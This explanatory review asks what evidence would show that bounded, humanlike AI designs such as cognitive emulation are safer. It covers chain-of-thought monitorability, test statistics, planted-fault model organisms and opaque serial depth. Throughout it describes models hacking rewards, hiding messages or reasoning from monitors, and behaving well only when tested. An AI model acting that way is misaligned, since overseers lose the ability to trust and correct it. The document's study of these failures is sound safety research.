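# What evidence would show that AI systems confined to bounded, humanlike reasoning are safer

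## The proposed designs and their safety claims

Bounded, humanlike designs for artificial intelligence (AI) would build a system from small steps that people can read and that resemble human reasoning, and would keep its abilities within limits its builders know in advance. The most fully developed is cognitive emulation, which Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). They had founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, with Sid Black in late 2021. Two proposals from 2022 share much of its reasoning: process supervision, from the research organisation Ought (2022), and externalised reasoning oversight, from Tamera Lanham, then a trainee on an AI safety research programme. All three respond to the worry that the usual way of building AI produces systems that work well for reasons nobody can state, so nobody can say with much confidence where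 they will stop working or what they will do then.

### Language models and how people train them

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it computes a probability for every possible next token xₜ₊₁. The software around the network picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

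In most models, each run goes through the same fixed number of layers, which caps how many calculations can follow one another before the next token appears. A longer calculation has to pass through the text. For example, a model that must multiply 17 by 24 and answer at once has to do all the work inside the network. If it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, later runs can read those numbers and only have to add them. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* concluded from the cap that once a task is complicated enough, some of the work must show up in the text, where a monitor (a person or program that looks for misbehaviour) can read it. However, a model doesn't have to write down work that fits inside a single run. Computation that affects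 the answer without appearing in the chain of thought is called unwritten reasoning.

Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing, which is why its chain of thought reads like human language. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outcome feedback scores only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests, while process feedback scores the individual steps. End-to-end training means training a whole system on its results without prescribing its internal methods.

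A system can have parts with distinct roles and still be trained end to end. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hand-written rules. It has three networks: one turns observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the third estimates how good a state is and which actions to consider. Training adjusts all three together, for reward and for consistency with one another, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a player would recognise, and a person may be unable to read the second network as a model of the game.

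Ought illustrates the alternative with a review of medical studies. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements might specify the question, search for papers, and check whether each one addresses the question in people like her, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. She would summarise the papers that pass, or broaden the question and search again if none do. A designer could give each step to a separate model trained on human demonstrations of that step. People would then trust the answer because they understand how the steps fit together. Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted because they understood its plan and its modules well. They had no record of similar telescopes to rely on.

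### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture illustrates the aim with chess: a system should play well because it thinks about the game the way a strong human player does. The emulation is logical rather than physical, so it doesn't involve simulating neurons. A component emulates a piece of human thinking if its outputs and effects match what a person reasoning that way would produce. It may run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as nothing unaccounted for happens underneath. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark code "unsafe" wherever that guarantee lapses, so that readers know where to look for those errors.

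Cognitive emulation differs from uploading, the older idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer. People might trust an upload because they trust the person and the copying process, but the copy itself remains a black box. Trust in a cognitive emulation is supposed to come from understanding the finished system.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. This includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture concedes that useful systems will need some Magic, but aims to use little of it and to keep track of where each piece is and why it is there. Builders could then hope to predict what the system can do and keep it bounded, meaning that its capabilities have an upper limit that people know in advance and can enforce. Conjecture contrasts this with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose users kept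 finding new abilities long after its release.

Conjecture proposes keeping AI systems within a roughly human range of abilities because that range is familiar. It argues that laws and institutions are implicitly designed for agents with such abilities, so a system that stayed in that range would fit them and would tend to fail as people do. Its litmus test is that if cognitive emulations replaced the people in any arrangement, the arrangement should carry on without breaking or behaving very differently. Conjecture claims only that we know far better where human thinking works tolerably and how bad things get when it doesn't, not that people are inherently safe.

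The remaining ingredient is people's ability to work toward almost any goal, as paid workers do. Conjecture expects an emulation to inherit this flexibility without most emotions, values and desires. But Conjecture also says that existing institutions rely partly on emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints, so a worker without them might not pass the swap test.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published in July 2023, translates these aims into four things to avoid: scaling models up without a cap, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and unsupervised optimisation of a system's whole way of choosing actions. The company proposed building libraries of modules that each handle a human-level task, keeping a person in the loop, and using language models sparingly. Some Magic remains in the design because it still uses language models.

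Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave a more concrete picture in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They argue that engineers grow today's AI when they should write it, and they point to Voyager as a hint of the alternative. In Voyager, the language model GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, such as one for crafting a chest, and later programs can call earlier ones. The system stores what it learns as code that a person can read. Leahy and Alfour add that a similar system with free use of a computer would be unsafe by default, and that Voyager's library soon picked up badly organised programs, such as one for mining five pieces of coal that is labelled version two. Cognitive emulation is the fifth and last phase of their roadmap, after infrastructure, a new programming language, and methods for making systems first broader and then deeper.

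Leahy and Alfour's 2023 proposal acknowledges several limits. It describes the approach as a slower path to artificial general intelligence, and compares the difference to that between Deep Blue, a chess program that took a great deal of bespoke human work, and AlphaZero, which was in a sense simpler and also much stronger. It withholds most technical detail, on the ground that other companies are racing to build the most powerful systems they can. It also says the approach would not solve misuse, since a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster. Conjecture's July text describes the hoped-for gain as a move from the risk of misalignment, where a system pursues ends its builders never intended, to the risk of misuse. The 2024 roadmap repeats that the approach does not solve misuse. Its major omission, for a plan to emulate human cognition, is that it postpones explaining what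 human cognition is and how to achieve it.

### Two related designs

Cognitive emulation restricts the parts a system may contain, while Ought's proposal, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, restricts the training signal. Designers split a long task into short subtasks that make sense on their own (decomposition), and people supply demonstrations and feedback for each subtask. Designers do not train the whole system on its final results. Ought gives two reasons for this. Some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, don't produce results in time to train on them. When results are available, corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable system trained to score well than doing the task. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

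Ought acknowledges that developers who start with a sensible decomposition and train all the parts to improve one overall measure will usually get better results, but the parts will soon stop doing what their labels suggest. There are also many designs between purely process-based and purely outcome-based systems. A question-answering system might use separate models to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, but learn which queries to write from those that lead to highly rated answers. OpenAI's WebGPT worked this way. Ought hopes only that most systems will be largely process-based by the time AI transforms the economy, with small amounts of outcome training mixed in.

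Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight*, from August 2022, keeps the large pretrained model but restricts it to reasoning in writing, so that overseers can inspect the reasoning before anything acts on the answer. Researchers had recently found that step-by-step prompting raised models' scores on logic and mathematics problems, so it seemed that the restriction might not hurt performance much. The proposal requires tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and tools that scan the text for deception or power-seeking and block the action if they find it.

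For the second condition, Lanham suggested giving the model fewer layers, so that it can do less serial computation in one run, or training a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state while the model is still writing, and penalising the model whenever the guess is correct. Lanham also warned that training a model to produce reasoning that people approve of might teach it to disguise its reasoning, or even to hide messages in innocent wording. A year later, in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models' answers sometimes don't depend on the reasoning they have written, and that this varies with the task and the model's size. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* explores model designs that do more of their reasoning in text.

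### Six claims

Conjecture, Ought and Lanham do not present their case for safety as a list, but it comes apart into six claims.

1. The written steps do the work. What a person reads is what produced the answer. A chain of thought that reflects the computation behind the answer is faithful.
2. Little reasoning goes unwritten. The network does not carry out long or important deliberation that never reaches the page.
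3. Safe steps make a safe whole. If each step passes inspection, so does the result of combining them.
4. Capability stays within known limits. The builders can say beforehand what the system cannot do, and can keep it that way.
5. Failures are of familiar human kinds, so that existing habits of supervision catch them or contain the damage.
6. The capability cost is bearable. Capability cost is the performance, speed or money that people give up to keep a system legible (written so that a competent person can follow and check it) or bounded.

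The first two claims are easy to confuse. A model that recommends a supplier might write out an honest comparison of prices and use it, but also favor the company whose name was most common in its training data, without writing that down. The written steps would affect the recommendation, as claim 1 requires, but claim 2 would fail. Both claims therefore need testing in a single model. In an assembled system whose second component receives only the text passed on by the first, claim 1 holds between the components almost by construction, setting aside codes hidden in the wording. Claim 2 then depends on how much can happen inside one component.

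Claim 3 matters more when the decomposition is finer. For example, one module might list a firm's employees, another draft a friendly message about a password reset, and a third send messages to a list. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they make a phishing attack. Harm can also arise as a side effect that does not appear in any step, and then even a monitor who reads every line has to foresee it unaided.

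Claim 4 is hard to pin down because human-level ability in one component implies little about the system's speed or the number of copies running. A system that reasons like a competent analyst but finishes a day's work in a minute and runs in ten thousand copies exceeds the human range in a way that matters to any institution built around analysts. The limit may also be easy to remove. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Leahy said he expected that someone could make such a system superhumanly intelligent just by changing variables, and that its safety argument would then fail. Claim 4 therefore depends on who controls the settings as well as on the design.

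Claim 5 helps only to the extent that people manage human failures well, which critics of the proposal dispute. Claim 6 is in tension with the earlier claims. Smaller components leave less room for unwritten reasoning, but they usually cost more to build and run, and they add connections where claim 3 can fail. Cognitive emulation needs all six claims. Ought's design and Lanham's could both work without claims 4 and 5, but Lanham's depends much more on claims 1 and 2 because its main safeguard is the written text, which a single large network produces.

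### The first critics

Early readers of Conjecture's cognitive emulation agenda mostly complained that they could not tell what it was. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), anonymous reviewers found it hard to evaluate because Conjecture was withholding the details, which they thought mattered more because the agenda seemed extremely ambitious. They noted that Conjecture had not answered commenters who asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan. They suggested that if secrecy was necessary, Conjecture could at least show the plan to a few trusted safety researchers.

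Some of the unanswered questions concerned the safety case. Readers asked which existing systems were evidence that powerful AI could be built from understandable parts. They also asked whether understanding a system's present abilities would let anyone forecast its later ones, given that a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain would not reveal what the child could do at thirty. Finally, they asked for an example of an experiment the agenda would include. Leahy and Alfour's 2024 roadmap supplied software tools, a programming language and an order of work, but no experiment whose result could count against the safety claims.

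## What a fair test would have to compare

An experiment can test the safety claims only if it defines "safer" so that its results could contradict them. A bounded, humanlike system is safer than an end-to-end system if, at equal capability and on the same tasks, it fails less often, its failures do less damage, or people catch them sooner.

A gain on one of these measures can hide a loss on another, so it helps to combine them. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the expected loss from one use of a system as

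P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm.

Suppose an AI system handles refunds and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Reviewers stop nine in ten of those errors, and each one they miss costs £200. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × £200, or 20p per refund. If a legible system made as many errors but its written steps helped reviewers stop 19 in 20, the loss would fall to 10p. The formula leaves out harm that involves no failure, such as when a system does exactly what a malicious user wants. A test should report that harm separately.

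Srivastava also argues that evidence applies to a whole configuration, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Conjecture wants to keep a person in the loop, so if the bounded system had a human reviewer and the comparison system did not, the test would mostly measure the reviewer's effect.

### Why the two systems must be equally capable

Limited ability limits the harm a system can do, so a count of completed harms can make a less capable agent look safer even when it is more willing to do harm. For example, a clumsy agent might attempt half of the harmful requests it receives but complete only a fifth of its attempts, while a skilled agent attempts a fifth of the requests and completes nine in ten of its attempts. The clumsy agent would do harm on 10% of requests and the skilled one on 18%.

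At least one widely used benchmark, AgentHarm, has this problem. It scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentHarm and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Of the 18 models with AgentHarm results, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Not every weak model scored well on safety, though. Mixtral-8x22B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions but got 0.24 for safety.

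The relationship between capability and safety depends on what researchers measure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more without being attacked. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for differences in capability. They have to match the systems directly, for example by comparing ones that succeed equally often on harmless tasks.

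The test should match systems on capability, although a defender of cognitive emulation could object that limited ability is the design's main benefit. A developer can also get limited ability by using an older or smaller end-to-end model, so the design deserves credit only for whatever safety it adds to that, including any better assurance that the limit will hold.

A fair test also has to count false alarms. In R-Judge, another of the four benchmarks, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" earns 0.690 on its main measure, which beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. A monitor that flagged everything would be useless, but it could help a bounded system score well on a measure like this.

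### What would count for and against each claim

Before testing, researchers should write down which results would support a claim and which would count against it, including any thresholds. Otherwise they can make almost any result fit the claim. For each of the six claims, the table gives one observation of each kind, where "the rival" means an equally capable end-to-end system.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
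|---|---|---|
| 1. The written steps do the work | Altering a written step changes the answer in the way the altered step implies | The answer usually survives when testers delete or reverse the steps that supposedly lead to it |
| 2. Little reasoning goes unwritten | Without written steps, the system fails tasks above a difficulty set in advance | The system solves many of those tasks without writing anything |
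| 3. Safe steps make a safe whole | On tasks designed to produce harm by combination, reviewers who check steps singly miss few harmful results | Harmful results often come from steps that reviewers approved one by one |
| 4. Capability stays within known limits | The builders list tasks the system cannot do, and a well-funded outside team fails to make it do any of them | The team succeeds at a listed task by changing a setting, adding a tool or running more copies |
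| 5. Failures are of familiar human kinds | Experienced managers catch more of the system's errors than of the rival's | Managers catch no more of its errors, or are confidently wrong about where it will fail |
| 6. The capability cost is bearable | The system matches the rival's results within a budget that intended users accepted beforehand | Users who try both switch to the rival because of price, speed or quality |

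Correct answers alone cannot settle claims 1 and 2. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model may reach an answer by recalling it, by associating words, or by searching through intermediate steps, and accuracy doesn't reveal which. Naming a logical fallacy may need only recall, and a mathematics problem may need little more from a model that has trained on 10,000 similar ones. On such questions, the written steps may play no part in producing the answer, whether in a single model or an assembled system. The test therefore needs unfamiliar problems that take several steps.

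### Faithfulness and monitorability

Even if the written steps show how a system reached its answer, they make it safer only if somebody can use them. A system is monitorable if an observer can detect its misbehaviour from its reasoning, actions or outputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful to its internal computation does not by itself establish that the model is monitorable, or the reverse. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, which must reach a verdict from what the model produces.

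Honest reasoning and effective monitoring could each occur without the other. A model might honestly write out a proof that is too hard for its monitor to check. Another might copy from an answer key and invent a derivation, but a monitor might still catch it because the copied answer includes a misprint from the key.

Li and colleagues ran two experiments that nearly match these cases. In one, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the model's stated reasoning reflects its computation, though the statistical significance is borderline.

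Three other language models then voted on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but their accuracy was only 0.42, below the 0.53 they would have scored by always voting "correct". For example, they accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program overflow its memory, although every function involved stops at the same null character. Two people who judged the analyses agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the task was feasible and that the low accuracy was due to the models used as monitors.

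The other experiment added a note to factual questions saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning text and knew the right answers perfectly sorted 22 cases by whether the note had swayed the model. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning text added nothing. About 73% of the texts mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the network failed. The texts' faithfulness is therefore unverified, but Li and colleagues do not conclude that the texts are unfaithful.

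### How much a clean record proves

The failures that matter most are often rare, so many tests will find none. If a system fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

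Small tests often miss rare failures. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tests skills for robots, considers a rule that passes any skill with no safety aborts in 100 runs. Under that rule, a skill with a true abort rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three thousand rewordings of ten office tasks may be closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000, and they give no bound for a different kind of task. The bound doesn't cover failures that nobody would have noticed, either. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it.

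Comparing two systems is harder still. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people may end up comparing a pessimistic bound for one option with an ordinary estimate for the other. Suppose an end-to-end system fails four times in 3,000 runs and a bounded system never fails in the same number of runs. If their true failure rates were the same, all four failures would still fall on the end-to-end system about 1 time in 16. The result suggests that the bounded design is safer, but it is far from showing it.

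When failures are rare, a short clean record is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe system never fails while an unsafe one fails on average once in 1,000 runs. An unsafe system would get through 50 runs without failing 95% of the time, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calculates for a similar test. By Bayes' rule, 50 clean runs lower the probability that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. After 3,000 clean runs, that probability would be just under 5%.

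If an unsafe system recognises tests and behaves well in them, extra runs don't help, because a safe system would produce the same clean record. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the strength of the evidence depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems respond. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of system, its failure would give no evidence about which kind was being tested.

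### Models with planted faults

To learn how a test responds to unsafe systems, researchers need systems they know are unsafe. Natural misbehaviour is hard to use because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes, the truth about it is often unknown. So researchers train a fault into a model and call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. They might train a model to favour one supplier, keep a copy without the fault, and measure how often a monitor flags each. Kaur's calculation requires those two rates.

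But the training can damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that the fault appears when it should and only then, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its text and internal activity otherwise look like the original's. They examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models scored about 14% lower than the original on conversation, and their chains of thought were easy to tell from the original's. Retraining them with a gentler method reduced both problems. The models that recovered the most general ability also tended to have hidden rules that became easier to find with one tool for reading a network's internal activity. In a different set of models, some training methods left internal traces that revealed the fault. A detection method can therefore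 look either worse or better on a planted fault than it would on a natural one.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) has a design that could check for this. It trains models with real faults, corrected versions of those models, and artificially altered copies of the corrected versions, to compare how the real and artificial faults behave. For a bounded system, researchers would also need to plant faults spread over several components, with each step looking harmless, because a fault inside one component doesn't test claim 3.

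### Carrying results over to confined systems

Most of the available evidence comes from ordinary reasoning models, each a single network that writes out its reasoning, whereas Conjecture wants to build systems from separate components. Kaur gives three requirements for generalising from any safety test: there must be enough trials, the test inputs must resemble those in real use, and passing must reflect a lasting property of the system, not familiarity with the test. A result that meets these requirements carries over to another design only if whatever caused it is present there too.

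In an ordinary model, the expert's note sits in the same text as the question, and every later step can draw on it. In an assembled system, one component might read that text and pass only a list of relevant facts to a second component, which answers. The note could then affect the answer only through that list. So even if an ordinary model hid the note's influence, the assembled system might not, although the first component could still slant its list. Researchers would have to run the test again on the assembled system. By contrast, a finding about how much a network can work out in a single run should also apply to any component that uses a similar network with similar training.

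Favorable results are no easier to transfer from one system design to another. A monitor that catches a harmful plan in one continuous chain of thought might miss the same plan when it is spread across the notes of five components.

The cleanest evidence would come from building a confined system and an end-to-end system from the same base model, then giving them the same tasks, tools, reviewers and monitor. Later changes to either system could still make the result out of date. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. If that worked, it would give an advantage to systems with separate parts, because replacing one part would not require retesting everything. But Srivastava describes the scheme as untested, and a new part can also change how the old ones interact.

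### What developers publish

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their models' written reasoning by mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
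- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- uplift, meaning how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only actions

All three companies report uplift fully but the other four only in part. For example, none publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. The companies also define and measure these things differently and rely mostly on private evaluations, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results or compare one company with another.

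Uplift is the closest to a fair comparison because it holds the model fixed and changes only what the monitor can see. But a test of bounded designs has to compare different designs under the same monitor, and the published figures don't come from such a test. Outsiders would also need to know how developers trained each system, including whether they rewarded or penalised the content of its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman left most such information off their list of priorities because developers are much less likely to reveal it and outsiders often could not verify it. They recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, either through evaluators who work inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation.

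## Theoretical limits on unwritten reasoning

Claim 2, that little reasoning goes unwritten, has more theory behind it than the other five claims. This theory defines precisely how a fixed number of layers limits unwritten reasoning in transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all leading language models.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and for every earlier one. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but it can return to a lower layer only through the written token, which enters at the bottom on the next run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought.

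Suppose a network has 40 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If a calculation takes 100 steps, and each step needs the previous result, the network must write down intermediate results at least twice before answering. Writing a thousand meaningless filler tokens instead would let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer one, because a result that moves to a later token also moves up a layer.

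The argument shows only that the reasoning uses some information in the text. People might not understand that information, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learn from human writing, but warn that much more training on results could weaken this tendency.

The written reasoning may also be incomplete. A model that audits a company's accounts may have to write out a long reconciliation, but choosing which discrepancy to leave out might take few enough steps to fit inside a single run. Still, models often write down reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues treat this habit as a separate, less robust reason for optimism, because a model might lose it if training rewarded short reasoning or if the model learned that someone was reading.

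Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, makes the argument more exact. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems that a parallel computer could solve in a fixed number of rounds. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. One of their test tasks amounts to following five cups through a long list of shuffles. On tasks like this, their models needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't. The claim that these tasks need serial steps rests partly on conjectures about parallel computation, which most experts believe.

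He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. They call the best accuracy that any procedure of fixed depth can reach the task's ceiling. They prove that if the chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, the transformer cannot beat the ceiling, however it was trained. In a version of the cup task with 60 possible answers, small transformers that wrote out their steps solved lists of every length tried, from 8 to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The proofs don't require the text to be honest or readable, so they support claim 1 only in the weak sense that the text contributes to the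 computation.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a network can do before it writes, because people disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a replacement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. If the network computes a function f, then

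depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C.

A function's depth is the minimum depth of any circuit, up to a size limit, that computes it. Taking the minimum prevents a wasteful circuit from making an easy function look deep, and the size limit prevents a gigantic lookup table from making any function look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point that people can read, such as a token, and the next.

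The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then repeatedly adding the totals in pairs, takes ten rounds. Much of a transformer's work consists of large sums, so widening the network adds little depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 steps with 1 billion weights, 6,206 with 4 billion, 8,754 with 12 billion and 11,662 with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

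Other designs can allow far deeper unwritten reasoning. A model that feeds its internal state back into itself in place of a written token multiplies its depth by the number of times it does so. If a model can store unreadable notes in a lasting memory and build on them later, its number of layers and the length of its text no longer limit that depth.

### A measure that developers can settle before training

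Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever does the calculation decide which points count as readable. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or considering what training pushed that information towards. The first check requires a finished model, and the second requires a judgement about how much training is too much.

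Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a fixed rule instead. An earlier version of their paper appeared in September 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under the rule, a point in the computation counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- The model began by learning to imitate human-understandable material there, which can include code and images as well as prose.
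- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that early training, apart from a few markers with clear meanings of their own.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal state.

A developer can check all three from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so it can know the depth before paying for a training run. However, the measure ignores how ordinary training later changes the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, each token still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately because nobody can reliably predict legibility in advance, and they also want developers to test monitorability directly.

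They work through Gemma 3's smallest model as an example. It has 26 layers. Twenty-two of them look back over at most 512 tokens and cost up to 73 steps each. The other four look back over as many as 32,768 tokens and cost up to 79 steps, because combining 32,768 items in pairs takes 15 rounds and combining 512 takes nine. Producing the next token adds 32 steps, so the bound is

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

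Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model. The two bounds are consistent because Sheffield and colleagues count any operation on two 32-bit values as one step, which lets them merge several smaller operations. A depth figure therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same method. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. They also estimate that the depth of standard transformers would double only every three to four years if current trends continued, so a sudden jump would probably reflect a design change.

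### Recurrent depth

One such change is recurrent depth, in which a network runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If it runs L layers R times, it can do about L × R sequential steps per token. The 40-layer network above had to write at least twice during its 100-step calculation. If it ran its layers three times per token, it could do 120 steps per token and finish the calculation without writing anything before the answer.

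Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Kahn (2026), a journalist at *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI had used this method of repeating layers for part of its Astra model.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes a model that loops only the middle of its network. Two opening layers turn the text into an internal state, four core layers revise that state repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the eight layers act like 132 (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). The core receives the original input again on every loop, which keeps the process stable. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can change it afterwards. On fairly easy science questions, the model scored 49%,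 65%, 69% and 70% at four increasing loop counts, so the last increase hardly helped there.

Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. An ordinary network with 44 layers would also have about as much room for unwritten steps as Nanbeige. The safety difference is that the number of layers, L, is fixed once a network exists, but someone may be able to raise the number of loops, R, by changing a setting. This is a literal case of Leahy's worry that changing variables could defeat a cognitive emulation's safety argument.

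Even a small R may not keep the depth low. The simple count assumes that each loop reads only what the same or an earlier loop computed for previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues note that Geiping and colleagues also propose a version that shares stored results between loops. An early loop on one token could then continue from where a late loop on the previous token stopped. A hidden calculation could continue this way for the length of the text, whatever words the model was writing.

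### How much depends on what counts as readable

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read. It also passes on a blend of possible tokens for each position, weighted by their probabilities, but this blend is a list of numbers rather than text.

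*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth under both assumptions. If the blends are unreadable, all 48 revisions form one unbroken computation and the bound is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 steps calculated for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If the blends are readable, the count restarts at each revision and the bound is 23,571 steps, 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger bound would be about a third as high in normal use.

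Deciding whether an internal state counts as readable therefore changes the result by a factor of 26, ten times the difference in depth between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. A developer who had promised to stay under a depth limit could meet it by arguing that the state was readable.

Engels and colleagues have some evidence for the favourable reading. When they removed every token with a probability below 3% from the blends, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, those tests used answers spanning many blocks, which the model writes in order, so they provide less evidence about reasoning inside a single block.

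Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then overwrote it. The finished text therefore left out a step that the calculation needed, although a monitor with access to the earlier revisions could have found it. They call their case for readability "not airtight".

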